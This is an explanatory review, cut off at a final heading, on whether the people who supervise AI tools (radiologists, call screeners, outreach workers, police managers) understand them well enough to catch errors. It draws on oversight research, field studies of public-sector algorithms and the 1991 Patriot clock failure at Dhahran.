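# Do the people who directly supervise AI tools understand them well enough to oversee them?

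## What does a person need to know to oversee an AI tool?

Human oversight of AI means that at least one person watches what an AI system does and can step in when it goes wrong. Most commonly, the software makes a recommendation, and someone who knows the field accepts or rejects it. The European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for the systems it classes as high-risk. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) observe in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that people in many fields now regard human oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard. Relying on this safeguard means assuming that the person overseeing the tool understands it well enough to notice a bad output.

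Gaube and colleagues describe a hospital AI tool that analyses CT scans of the head for fresh bleeding, highlights suspect regions and assigns each scan a probability. A radiologist or emergency doctor looks at the scan and the tool's marks, then decides whether to intervene. The hospital relies on this doctor to notice if the tool has marked a harmless shadow or missed a real bleed.

The doctor is the *frontline supervisor*, the person who works directly with the tool and whose job is to check, correct or stop it. Other people probably chose, configured and tested it. The *provider* is the company that built the tool and chose its training data. *Engineers and data staff*, at the provider or in the hospital's own digital team, connect it to the imaging archive, set the score at which it raises a flag, and watch for drift, a change in its accuracy over time. *Senior management* buys the tool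 and decides what it is for, perhaps through a governance committee that restricts it to certain patient groups. *Middle managers*, such as a clinical lead or the senior radiologist who audits finished reports, write the local working rules and can suspend the tool. The hospital is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the tool.

One person can hold more than one of these roles. A radiologist who overrides the tool for one patient and later reports a run of similar mistakes to the clinical safety officer is both its user and one of its overseers. But a frontline supervisor works case by case, and some problems, such as drift, may show only when someone looks at hundreds of cases together.

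### Mental models and the kinds of knowledge in them

Everyone in the hospital who deals with the tool has a mental model of it, a working idea of what it does, how it does it and when it fails. The term comes from cognitive psychology, and researchers use it loosely. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, point out that studies draw out mental models through interviews, drawings or prediction tests, and that each method depends on different assumptions about what a mental model is. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, considers a mental model good if it lets a user interpret, predict and mentally simulate a system and know its limits. *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses a narrower definition, which covers the system's strengths, weaknesses and error boundaries.

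A user's mistaken belief about an AI tool can do harm even when the software works as designed. Sanchez and colleagues give the example of a programmer who believes that a coding agent cannot read the files listed in .gitignore, the list of files that version-control software should leave out. The agent can read them, so the programmer may end up sending sensitive data to an outside company.

"Understanding the tool" can refer to three kinds of knowledge. *System knowledge* is knowing how the tool works, including its inputs, target, training data and operating modes. *Reliability knowledge* is knowing how often, and in which cases, the tool is wrong in the setting where people use it. *Task knowledge* is the ability to judge the case without the tool, which for the radiologist means reading the scan.

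People often have one of these without the others. An engineer at the provider may know the model's design in full but not how to read a CT scan or how the tool performs on a particular hospital's scanners.

People can also know a task without understanding the AI that helps them do it. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022) studied people who judge from videos whether blood vessels are flowing or stalled, and gave them an AI assistant for the same job. Afterwards, 72% disagreed or were unsure that they understood how the assistant decided, and 72% disagreed or were unsure that they understood what types of errors it made. The researchers had tuned some versions of the assistant to do better on one kind of vessel than on the other. Of the 33 people who answered after using one of those versions, 21 believed that it erred equally on both.

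The clearest test of reliability knowledge on its own is a game in *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019). Online workers decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Accepting Marvin's advice earned four cents when it was right and cost sixteen when it was wrong, so acceptance paid only if Marvin was right more than 80% of the time on that sort of object. Workers could instead press a button that gave the correct answer and earned nothing. The researchers generated the true answers at random, so workers could learn only where Marvin failed, and on average they did. One worker first noticed mistakes on small red circles, then on small blue ones, and eventually worked out that Marvin made mistakes on small circles of any colour. Most of this worker's wrong decisions came before round 45.

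That worker ended with an accurate picture of Marvin's failures while knowing nothing about how Marvin worked. The conditions were favourable, though. Workers got feedback after every decision, whereas a radiologist may wait weeks to learn whether a judgement was right, or may never find out. The pattern of errors was also simple, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove spam. When they made the pattern more complicated, scores fell.

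According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), organisations usually assign oversight either to experts in the field, who can judge whether an output is accurate, or to oversight experts trained to detect AI failures. Field experts have knowledge that no understanding of the software can replace. Bansal and colleagues mention a doctor who knows whether a patient actually takes the prescribed medicine, which may not appear in the records the tool reads.

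### When knowledge is enough, and what it depends on

An effective overseer needs more than knowledge. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and from this derive four conditions that an overseer must meet.

*Causal power* means that the person can change what the system does or what follows from it. A stop button that does not work does not provide this power. *Epistemic access* means knowing enough to recognise a risk and to tell which action would reduce it. *Self-control* means being able to choose a course of action and carry it through. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who lacks it because overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. *Fitting intentions* means wanting to do the job properly. A racist reviewer who overrides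 a university admissions tool whenever it ranks people of colour highly does not meet this condition.

Sterz and colleagues define moral responsibility as the combination of causal power, epistemic access and self-control. On this account, if a hospital gives a doctor the duty of catching a tool's errors but not the knowledge needed to catch them, the doctor is not morally responsible for the errors that get through.

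Understanding an AI tool well enough to supervise it is a matter of epistemic access, for which Sterz and colleagues require sufficient, not perfect, knowledge. How much is sufficient depends on the job. Somebody guarding a factory robot has to see that the arm is about to hit a colleague and know where the stop button is, but would gain little from a lecture on the robot's training data. A caseworker who reviews benefit decisions needs to know much more, because a wrong decision on a screen looks just like a right one. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, note that no clear standard yet exists for when an overseer sufficiently understands a system's limitations. An auditor can record that the person had training, or run an experiment that counts how many errors the person catches. Recording the training is easy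 but may reveal very little about what the person understands.

The other three conditions also affect epistemic access. It often depends on self-control, since an exhausted or inattentive person stops taking in what the screen shows. Intentions matter because checking takes effort. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who must pick the best candidates and also guard against unfair rankings. The manager may have reasons not to look very hard for unfairness.

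To oversee an AI tool, a person needs the power to change or stop what it does, as well as an understanding of it. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a report from the European Union's data protection supervisor, says that Ofqual had set up an external advisory group but gave it no power to alter how the algorithm was applied. The group's members could not have stopped the algorithm, however well they understood it.

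Even a supervisor who is alert, willing to act and has the power to do so may lack the relevant information. Gaube and colleagues break successful monitoring into three steps: the signs of trouble must reach the person, the person must notice them, and the person must read them correctly. Training can help with noticing and reading, but it doesn't help if a drift report goes only to the safety officer's dashboard, where the supervisor won't see it.

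### Oversight as error detection

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue that effective oversight depends on the reliable detection of errors. They propose to analyse it with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to measure how well people tell a signal from background noise. In oversight, the signal is a wrong output. Langer and colleagues also count unfair outputs as wrong, provided somebody first chooses a standard of fairness.

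The theory separates two things that a plain accuracy score mixes together. *Sensitivity* is how well the supervisor tells wrong outputs from correct ones. *Response bias* is how readily the supervisor reports an error, given the same evidence. Researchers estimate both from two proportions, which *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) defines for signals in general and which take this form in oversight:

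- Hit rate = wrong outputs that the supervisor rejects ÷ all wrong outputs
- False alarm rate = correct outputs that the supervisor rejects ÷ all correct outputs

Suppose that a tool produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong, and that the supervisor deals with them as follows.

| | Rejects | Accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Correct outputs | 95 | 855 | 950 |
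| All outputs | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The supervisor catches 30 of the 50 wrong outputs, a hit rate of 60%, and rejects 95 of the 950 correct ones, a false alarm rate of 10%. If each rejected correct output is replaced by a wrong decision, 115 errors remain, 20 that the supervisor missed and 95 that the supervisor introduced. With no supervisor there would have been 50. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* mentions research in which human oversight similarly introduced errors into AI outputs that had been accurate or fair.

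The assumption about replacements fits yes-or-no decisions, where rejecting the right answer leaves only the wrong one. It overstates the harm where a rejection only sends the case for a fresh look. In the example, the supervisor would do more good than harm if fewer than 30 of the 95 wrongly rejected outputs ended in a wrong decision, which is one reason task knowledge matters even after the supervisor thinks they have found a problem. The count also treats all errors as equally serious. A missed brain haemorrhage is far worse than an unnecessary second scan, so a hospital might sensibly accept many false alarms to catch a few more bleeds.

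In the yes-or-no case, a supervisor reduces the number of errors only when *H* × *e* is greater than *F* × (1 − *e*), where *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *H* is the hit rate and *F* is the false alarm rate. With 5% of outputs wrong, the hit rate has to be more than 19 times the false alarm rate. If the tool were wrong 20% of the time, the same supervisor would miss 80 errors and introduce 80 in every 1,000 outputs, leaving 160 instead of 200. The same care in checking can therefore reduce errors with a mediocre tool but add to them with a good one.

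Telling the supervisor to trust the tool more would reduce errors only slightly. The supervisor's sensitivity, written *d′*, equals *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *H* is the hit rate, *F* is the false alarm rate, and *z* converts a proportion into a distance on the standard bell curve. Here it is about 1.5. If the supervisor keeps that sensitivity but becomes more reluctant to reject outputs, so that the false alarm rate drops to 1%, the hit rate drops to about 21% and roughly 49 errors remain. Under the theory's usual assumptions, even the best possible level of trust would leave about 47 errors, down from 50. To prevent many more, the supervisor would have to get better at telling the tool's wrong outputs from its correct ones.

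*Automation bias* means following a machine's wrong advice, or failing to act because the machine raised no alarm. Sterz and colleagues quote an older definition, in which people use an automated aid "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Automation bias lowers the hit rate. EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, even among experienced radiologists. The bias has causes other than laziness. Sterz and colleagues observe that when a tool works reliably, it is rational to turn to other tasks, and that people then become careless after a long period without bad consequences.

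*Algorithm aversion* means rejecting a machine's correct advice, which raises the false alarm rate. *AI, Meet Human* (2024), a survey of systems that combine human and machine decisions, treats it as excessive doubt that adds needless checking. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed over 41,000 judgements on matters ranging from skin cancer to deepfake videos. When the AI contradicted a person's first answer, people rejected 66% of its correct advice and 80% of its wrong advice. (Berger and colleagues call following correct advice a "hit", the reverse of the usage here.) These figures exclude the two-thirds of cases in which person and machine agreed from the start, and they don't separate distrust of the machine from attachment to a first answer.

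### Two standards of success

Whether 115 errors count as a failure depends on the comparison. The tool alone would have made 50, so the supervisor added errors. But if the same person would have made 200 errors on those 1,000 cases without the tool, the pair cut the person's errors by more than two-fifths. One standard of success is that the pair makes fewer errors than the tool alone, and a less demanding one is that it makes no more than the person alone.

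Experiments mostly find that a person working with an AI does better than the person alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, the pairs performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone and 0.23 worse than the better partner. Where the AI was the better partner, the pairs performed 0.54 worse than the AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which used AI agents to search the newer literature and extract the results, found the same pattern for generative AI, with pairs performing 0.53 better than people alone and 0.35 worse than the better partner. The comparison with the better partner is based on 171 results and the comparison with people alone on 1,955, because few experimenters had tested the AI by itself.

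The benefit of pairing a person with an AI varies by task. One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, knowing the task would help a person know when the tool is reliable, but the experiment did not test this hypothesis directly.

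Vaccaro and colleagues accept comparing a person who uses an AI tool with the same person working alone where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, since the tool would never work by itself there. But if a hospital promises that a supervisor will catch the tool's mistakes, the comparison has to be with the tool alone. The hospital can keep that promise only if fewer errors reach patients when a radiologist checks the tool's work than would if no one did.

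## Who knows what about an AI tool inside an organisation?

Most of the close-up evidence on how knowledge of an AI tool spreads through an organisation comes from public services, where researchers have watched outreach workers, call screeners and police staff use one. In several of these workplaces, the people who were supposed to question the tool's output had not been told how it worked.

### A housing algorithm and the people who ran it

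Kuo, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI*, studied a US county where fewer than half of the people experiencing homelessness could be housed in the homes that became vacant. The county used to rank applicants with a questionnaire that took a long time to fill in. Officials worried that its very personal questions, such as one about exchanging sex for money, drew inaccurate answers and could retraumatise people. The county therefore worked with outside researchers on a replacement that uses government records. Kuo and colleagues call it the Housing Allocation Algorithm.

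A county worker asks a few questions to check that the applicant is eligible, then presses a button. The software pulls the applicant's records from the county's data warehouse and estimates how likely three things are over the next 12 months if the person stays homeless:

- more than four emergency room visits
- at least one psychiatric hospital stay paid for by Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes
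- at least one jail booking

It uses these estimates to produce a score from 1 to 10, where a higher score means a greater risk of harm. The worker then puts the applicant on the waiting lists that match the score. If the county's records on someone go back less than 90 days, the worker runs a questionnaire-based assessment instead, which also gives a score from 1 to 10. Workers can also use this assessment when they think the first score misjudges a person's vulnerability. In rare cases they can file a special request.

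The algorithm had been running for more than two years when Kuo and colleagues interviewed 21 people about it. Four were county outreach workers who ran it daily, five worked for non-profit services, and twelve were or had been homeless. The interviews averaged 108 minutes and used eight comic strips, one for each stage of the tool's design. Participants filled an empty panel with their own ideas before the researchers revealed what the county had chosen. The researchers had found those choices in long technical reports that the county had published.

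Kuo and colleagues write that the county intentionally withheld information from the workers who used the algorithm about how it worked, including how it calculated scores and weighed different facts. One worker's manager knew no more, because the developers had told him "don't ask what's in the sausage". So the workers used the scores they saw each day to form their own hypotheses about how the algorithm behaved and where it was less reliable.

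They also felt discouraged from acting on their doubts. One said of the second assessment that "we're really not supposed to do that". The same worker described a man diagnosed with schizophrenia who had lived in abandoned houses for two years and scored only three. The worker filed a special request for him, but these requests depend on an employee arguing hard for a particular person.

The four workers are a small group from a single outreach unit, and they were invited to take part through their manager. Kuo and colleagues did not give the developers the same interviews, so what the developers knew has to be inferred from their reports.

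### Guessing the score in child welfare

By 2021, 11 US states were using predictive analytics in child welfare, according to an American Civil Liberties Union survey that Saxena and Guha cite in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023). One of the most publicised tools is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced in August 2016. The county began the project in 2014, when it asked for proposals and selected a university team from Auckland to lead it, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019).

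The tool helps staff decide which reports of suspected child abuse or neglect to investigate. A call screener takes the report, gathers public records on the family and runs the tool, which gives a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child will later be placed outside the home. The screener then makes a recommendation, and a manager (whose job title is supervisor) makes the final decision. If the score is 18 or higher, a manager who doesn't want an investigation has to go through an override process. The screener and the manager are both frontline supervisors of the tool, since each can disagree with it.

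For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four managers. Most of them had used the tool for years but knew very little about how it worked or which data it used. One screener asked the interviewer which facts went into the score, and another wondered whether dead relatives could affect it. They remembered some training on how to run the tool and view the score, but few could recall receiving authoritative information about what counted towards it. The county had published such information on the web but gave its own staff very little, partly to stop them from adjusting the inputs to get the score they wanted.

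The staff experimented with the tool instead. Screeners read a family's history and bet on the score before running the tool. Some calculated a family's score twice, with and without a particular relative, to see how much that person affected it. Because the model's documentation was public, Kawakami and colleagues could compare what the staff had come to believe about the model with what it did.

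| What staff believed | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Repeated reports about a family raise the score | They did raise it |
| Younger alleged victims get higher scores | Largely true, since infants, toddlers and preschool children counted for more than teenagers |
| The more people in a report, the higher the score | More parents, alleged perpetrators or victims raised it, but more children lowered it |
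| The more contact a family has had with public services, the higher the score | It depended on the record: substance abuse raised the score slightly, neurotic disorders lowered it slightly, and welfare records had not counted since November 2018 |
| The type of allegation has little or no effect (some staff) | It had counted since 2018 |

The staff had worked out a good deal about the tool, and their guesses were often close. But one screener told the researchers that allegations had no effect on the score, then added new allegations of neglect and substance abuse to an old case and watched the score rise. A manager had seen a score change from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the inputs. Surprises like this led some staff to conclude that the tool was unreliable. They had some reason to be wary, because an earlier software fault had produced wrong scores in certain cases (*Heterogeneity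 in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, 2022).

This comparison comes closer than most field studies to testing what staff know about the system. However, Kawakami and colleagues did not mark each person's answers, and they could not establish whether staff knew how much each factor counted.

Staff's beliefs about the model affected how they worked. One person who thought that the type of allegation mattered held back when entering allegations that might raise the score unfairly. Others overrode high scores that they attributed to repeated reports by feuding parents. They were right that repeated reports can raise the score, but correctly guessing why a score is high doesn't prove that the child is safe.

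Elsewhere in the county, an internal analytics team could see how often staff overrode the highest scores and discussed the numbers at monthly meetings. The staff did not know what override rate the team considered acceptable. The override form had a box for explaining the decision, which the tool's designers had intended partly as a way to report errors. Some staff who filled it in got replies telling them why the score was right, and a few stopped using it. The caseworkers who later investigated the families never saw the score.

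For *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021) studied a child welfare agency in the Midwest that served about 900 families. Over eight months they observed 55 meetings and interviewed 20 members of staff. Seventeen of the 20 had not recognised that two tools they used every day were algorithms.

One of these was CANS (Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths). Caseworkers rate a foster child's behaviour and needs, and the software uses the ratings to recommend a level of foster care and calculate the foster parents' payment. Its training material describes it as an algorithm. When the interviewer asked about it directly, everyone realised that it was one.

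This is easy to overstate. Saxena and colleagues use "algorithm" for much simpler tools than most people would, and 17 of the 20 readily identified CANS as the tool that sets foster parents' pay. They knew at least how it affected payments, even though they didn't think of it as automated decision-making.

A more serious problem was that knowledge of CANS was scattered across the agency. Case managers rated the children, data specialists tracked the scores for signs of improvement, and finance staff approved the payments and wanted the forms in on time. Seventeen interviewees could not say which role or department the tool belonged to. The caseworkers knew that they and their colleagues often inflated the scores so that foster parents would get more money. Payments dropped when a child got better, which gave foster parents a reason to exaggerate problems too. Someone who tracked the scores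 to see whether children were recovering could easily be misled if they didn't know this.

### Intermediaries in the Dutch police

Staff in the child welfare agencies saw the scores themselves, but the Dutch police put specialists between the predictions and the people who acted on them. In 2013, the police introduced software that predicts where and when crime is likely, and nearly all of the country's 168 police stations came to use it. *Hotspots and Blind Spots*, by Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman, describes the new occupation that followed, the intelligence officer. At first, intelligence officers were only meant to help police officers make sense of the predictions, but over time they increasingly steered what the police did.

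The same three researchers later drew on 31 months of fieldwork for *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (2022). The intelligence officers worked between the machine learning specialists who built the model and the police managers who used the results. They began as messengers who passed on the predictions, then became interpreters who explained them, and finally curators who decided what the managers would see. They could not find out why the model had made a given prediction, and ended up using their own judgement instead.

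A police manager who sends a patrol to a neighbourhood "because the system predicts burglaries there" may actually be following an intelligence officer's opinion. That opinion could well be better than the prediction, but the manager would be supervising the officer instead of the model, perhaps without realising it, and would learn little about the model's accuracy.

Fest (2023) connects cases like this with a wider change in public administration. Officials who carry out policy in direct contact with citizens are losing much of their discretion to the data professionals who design, build and manage information systems. Police officers who lose discretion this way may also lose the chance to learn how the system works, since other people now make the choices they could have learned from.

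### What people say they know

Ethnographers can describe one workplace in detail but can't show how common its patterns are elsewhere. Surveys reach more people, but most are about AI in general and rely on respondents to describe their own knowledge.

Alrashed and Alsaheil surveyed 521 health professionals in Saudi Arabia in March 2026 (*Attitudes, perceptions, and factors influencing the adoption of artificial intelligence*, 2026). Administrators and managers were most likely to have heard of medical AI, but physicians were most likely to have used it.

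| Role | Respondents | Had heard of medical AI | Had used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrators and managers | 89 | 96.6% | 60.7% |
| Physicians | 160 | 93.1% | 66.9% |
| Allied health professionals | 197 | 85.3% | 38.6% |
| Nurses | 75 | 81.3% | 40.0% |

The survey went out through WhatsApp, LinkedIn, email and direct contact with hospitals, so people with an interest in AI may have been more likely to answer. More importantly, the figures measure reported awareness and use. A manager who has heard of medical AI may not know how often the hospital's own tool is wrong, and a nurse who says she has never used AI may unknowingly use software that contains it, like the caseworkers who didn't think of CANS as an algorithm.

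Some interview studies have a similar limitation. Cooper, Haroon and colleagues (2025), in *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, interviewed 20 British clinicians about a tool that was still in development, and 18 of them had little or no experience of AI in health care. Their answers help show what clinicians want from such a tool, but not whether users understand one.

*Differences in technical and clinical perspectives on AI validation in cancer imaging* (Chouvarda, Colantonio and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 30 technical and 19 clinical members of five EU-funded projects that develop AI for cancer imaging. The survey covered how they check whether a model works. About 80% of the clinical group said they did not know how to analyse a model's errors, while 63% of the technical group said they always carried out some form of error analysis. When asked about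 checks on new data before the model is applied to it, 42% of the clinical group answered "I don't know".

The clinicians in this survey were already working on AI projects, so doctors who are given a finished product probably know less about testing one. But the projects were building research prototypes, and teams whose product is already used on patients might check it more thoroughly.

The technical group's answers also suggest a limit on what a hospital can learn from its supplier. In that group, 53% looked into the reasons for a model's mistakes only if time allowed. Just 27% always tested the model on data with a realistic mix of cases, and that mix affects what share of its alarms are false. If the developers haven't done these analyses, possibly nobody has the knowledge about reliability that a radiologist lacks. The hospital could then train its staff for weeks and still be unable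 to tell them in which patients the tool tends to fail.

People who say they know how to analyse errors may still not know which errors a particular tool makes. Researchers can test that knowledge only if they know the right answer themselves, as they did with the blood-vessel assistant in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*. No survey of awareness would have detected the mistaken beliefs of that assistant's users.

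### What frontline staff know and designers do not

The outreach workers in the housing study did not know the algorithm's formula, but they knew a lot about the people whose records it used. They knew, for example, that free clinics and street medical teams do not keep medical histories in a form the software can use, and that young adults and people who have just become homeless may have few records of any kind. Others avoid hospitals after bad experiences, and one county worker said that "the lack of engaging in a service is not a lack of need". One formerly homeless man had gone to hospital in severe pain and left after staff searched him three times.

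Even when records exist, they can be misleading. The same worker described a person who visits the emergency room every week for two years and then stops coming. In the data this looks like an improvement, but the outreach team may find that the person has moved into a tent and is in worse health. Some visits also have little to do with illness, because people go to emergency rooms to get out of the cold.

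Other records were out of date. One woman had once been homeless because she grew up in foster care and had no family support, but she was now at risk because of ill health. She had tried to phone the county to update her information but could not reach anyone.

The worker explained that the county's programmes had also changed. The county used to house people who phoned for help, but later began to go out and look for those who didn't. The people it now reached were more vulnerable than the earlier callers, so the worker doubted that past profiles were still a good guide. This is a plausible case of drift that the worker noticed in the field and that would have been hard to see from the model's training data alone.

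Kuo and colleagues did not check any of these suspicions against what later happened to applicants. The workers could be right about every person they mentioned while the algorithm still ranked most applicants sensibly, because a few memorable cases are weak evidence about thousands of others. But the workers' accounts could have helped the developers decide what to investigate. For example, an analyst could use the records to test whether people who suddenly stop visiting hospitals are at high risk.

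When the county still used the questionnaire, staff at non-profit services could suggest new questions at least once a year. They told Kuo and colleagues that this stopped when the county switched to the algorithm. County workers said there was considerable doubt within the county that people without AI expertise could say anything useful about the algorithm.

The Allegheny call screeners had similar knowledge of individual families. In one case they realised that a score was high mainly because the inputs included the child's father, who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another the score was low, but the caller had mentioned a visiting relative who might be dangerous, and the model could not take this into account. The screeners also gave less weight to old records than the model did. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*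 (2022) quotes a worker who saw no connection between a prison term ten years ago and a child's safety today.

GroupLens, a research group whose members took part in the Allegheny work, credits the workers with reducing racial disparities in the tool's scores. In 2026 Rittenhouse reported that introducing the tool had reduced disparities between Black and White children, both in screening decisions and in removals from home. The findings are compatible because GroupLens compared the workers' decisions with the scores, while Rittenhouse looked at what changed when the workers received the scores. The workers may have corrected some of the model's unfairness and also made fairer decisions because they had its scores.

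Hospital developers have shown the same lack of frontline knowledge. Researchers writing in MIT Sloan Management Review followed 15 AI tools over five years at Duke Health, a hospital system in North Carolina. The heads of an intensive care unit had requested one of the tools because they wanted fewer of their beds taken up by patients with a certain kind of low-risk heart attack. A team that included cardiologists and data scientists worked on it for a year, but it failed within three weeks of its launch. The emergency doctors who were supposed to use it had to enter data outside their usual system, and they felt that its makers understood little about how an emergency room runs.

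The developers of a later tool, for patients with low-risk blood clots in the lungs, talked to the emergency doctors at the start. They learned that the doctors' real difficulty was arranging follow-up appointments, without which they could not safely send these patients home. Without knowing this, the developers could have built a model that identified the right patients but was still useless.

Developers at Duke also passed knowledge to doctors. Doctors who were going to use a tool for kidney disease did not know which score should count as high risk, so the developers gave them interactive charts showing what share of patients with each score had gone on to develop the disease. The charts gave doctors knowledge of the tool's reliability that they could use without lessons in machine learning.

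Developers don't always want frontline expertise, at least at first. For *When the Machine Meets the Expert* (2021), Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman followed the makers of a hiring tool, who alternated between excluding recruitment expertise from the system and including it. Frontline staff may have to use what they know even when designers ignore it. Saxena and Guha describe caseworkers who do "repair work" around faulty algorithms, fixing the disruption the algorithms cause while keeping up with their ordinary cases. Managers who see only that the cases get done may conclude that the algorithm works well.

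### Do managers and executives understand the tools better?

Managers have information that frontline staff lack, such as the reasons for buying a tool, its cost and the total number of overrides. The field studies give little sign that managers understand better how the tool works. The housing developers had told the outreach workers' manager not to ask. In Allegheny, all four managers whom Kawakami and colleagues interviewed had held their posts for at least five years, yet several had the same unanswered questions as the screeners about which facts counted and how much. Police managers in the Netherlands depended on the intelligence officers to tell them what the predictions meant.

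Senior officials can also misread why their staff disagree with a tool. In 2018 a deputy director of Allegheny's human services department said that screeners wanted to focus on the immediate allegation rather than the child's risk a year or two later, and that getting them to trust the score would take time. The staff Kawakami and colleagues met did doubt the score's reliability. But many also understood that the model predicted events over two years, and some thought this was the wrong basis for deciding whether a child needed help now, an objection that more trust in the score's accuracy would not have settled.

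People close to a project's leadership may see it very differently from its users. The Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Using a Machine Learning Tool to Support High-Stakes Decisions in Child Protection* summarises an article that presents the Allegheny tool as an example of human-centred design and credits its success partly to agency leadership. The county did respond to its staff on some points. In 2018, for example, it added the type of allegation to the model after staff asked for it, but several years later some of the same staff still did not know that the model used it.

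Researchers have still done little to test whether executives know more than their frontline staff. Few studies cover several levels of one organisation, and none of those discussed here asked frontline staff, managers, executives and engineers the same factual questions about the same tool. *Implementing algorithmic decision making tools in child welfare* comes fairly close because it covers both practitioners and leaders at two county agencies, but its interviews were about what shaped their views of a tool's usefulness. Chouvarda and colleagues asked technical and clinical staff the same questions, but the questions were about their general practice and the staff came from many institutions.

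For a proper comparison, researchers could simply ask everyone from the call screener to the department's director what outcome the score predicts, whether adding another child to a report raises or lowers it, and how often children with low scores later turn out to have been in danger. The model's documentation would give the correct answers to the first two questions. To answer the third, researchers would have to follow up the cases that the county had decided not to investigate.

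## What do accident investigations show about knowledge that never reached the operators?

After a fatal accident, investigators can often obtain the engineers' records, the messages sent to users, and the operators' own accounts, all concerning the same machine. Field researchers rarely get this combination. Sometimes investigators can even establish the date when one office learned of a weakness that the operators never heard about. Most of the systems involved are older automation rather than what people now call AI, and the operators were soldiers, sailors and pilots, but they were frontline supervisors like the radiologist and the call screener.

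### A warning without a number

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot battery, which consists of a radar, a control computer and interceptor missiles, was protecting the air base there. When a Patriot radar detects an object, the computer predicts where it should appear next, and the radar looks there to confirm that it is a missile. At Dhahran the prediction was so far off that the battery never engaged the Scud.

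The US Congress asked its auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), to find out why. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the error to the computer's clock, which counted tenths of a second from start-up. The computer stored numbers in only 24 bits, so when it converted this count into seconds, it cut off a tiny part of the result. It lost about 95 billionths of a second per count. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million counts, the error had grown to a third of a second, in which a Scud travels more than half a kilometre.

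| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in where the radar looked (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of operation, the shift was large enough for the radar to miss a Scud. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. Restarting the system would have taken 60 to 90 seconds and reset the error to zero.

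The first evidence of the problem came from users. Israeli commanders had attached data recorders to their Patriots, but US commanders had refused to because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. On 11 February, the Army's Patriot Project Office in Alabama received the Israeli data, which showed that the search area had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The office knew that the system failed at a shift of 50%. Since the error grows in proportion to time, officials could have multiplied eight hours by 2.5 to find the 20-hour limit, but GAO found that they did not.

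Officials corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they sent users a message warning that "very long run times" could make the targeting inaccurate, but the message didn't say how many hours was too long. Officials later explained that they had assumed no one would run a battery long enough for it to lose its targets, so they saw no need for more detailed guidance. The Army had originally wanted the Patriot for Europe, where a battery would shoot at aircraft and move on after a few hours, but in Saudi Arabia the batteries stayed in one place and kept running.

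The corrected software arrived in Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the strike. Army officials blamed the delay on the difficulty of arranging wartime transport. According to Army documents described in The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), the software tape had reached Saudi Arabia on 24 February. In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding instead says that specialists did not prioritize the upgrade because they doubted that anyone would leave the computer on for so long.

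The soldiers at Dhahran needed to know that the system stops working after 20 hours and to be told to restart it before then. They didn't need to understand its 24-bit arithmetic. The project office also didn't know how long crews were running the batteries, which any crew could have told it. Restarting the battery would have given it a chance to fire at the Scud, though it might still have missed.

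### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

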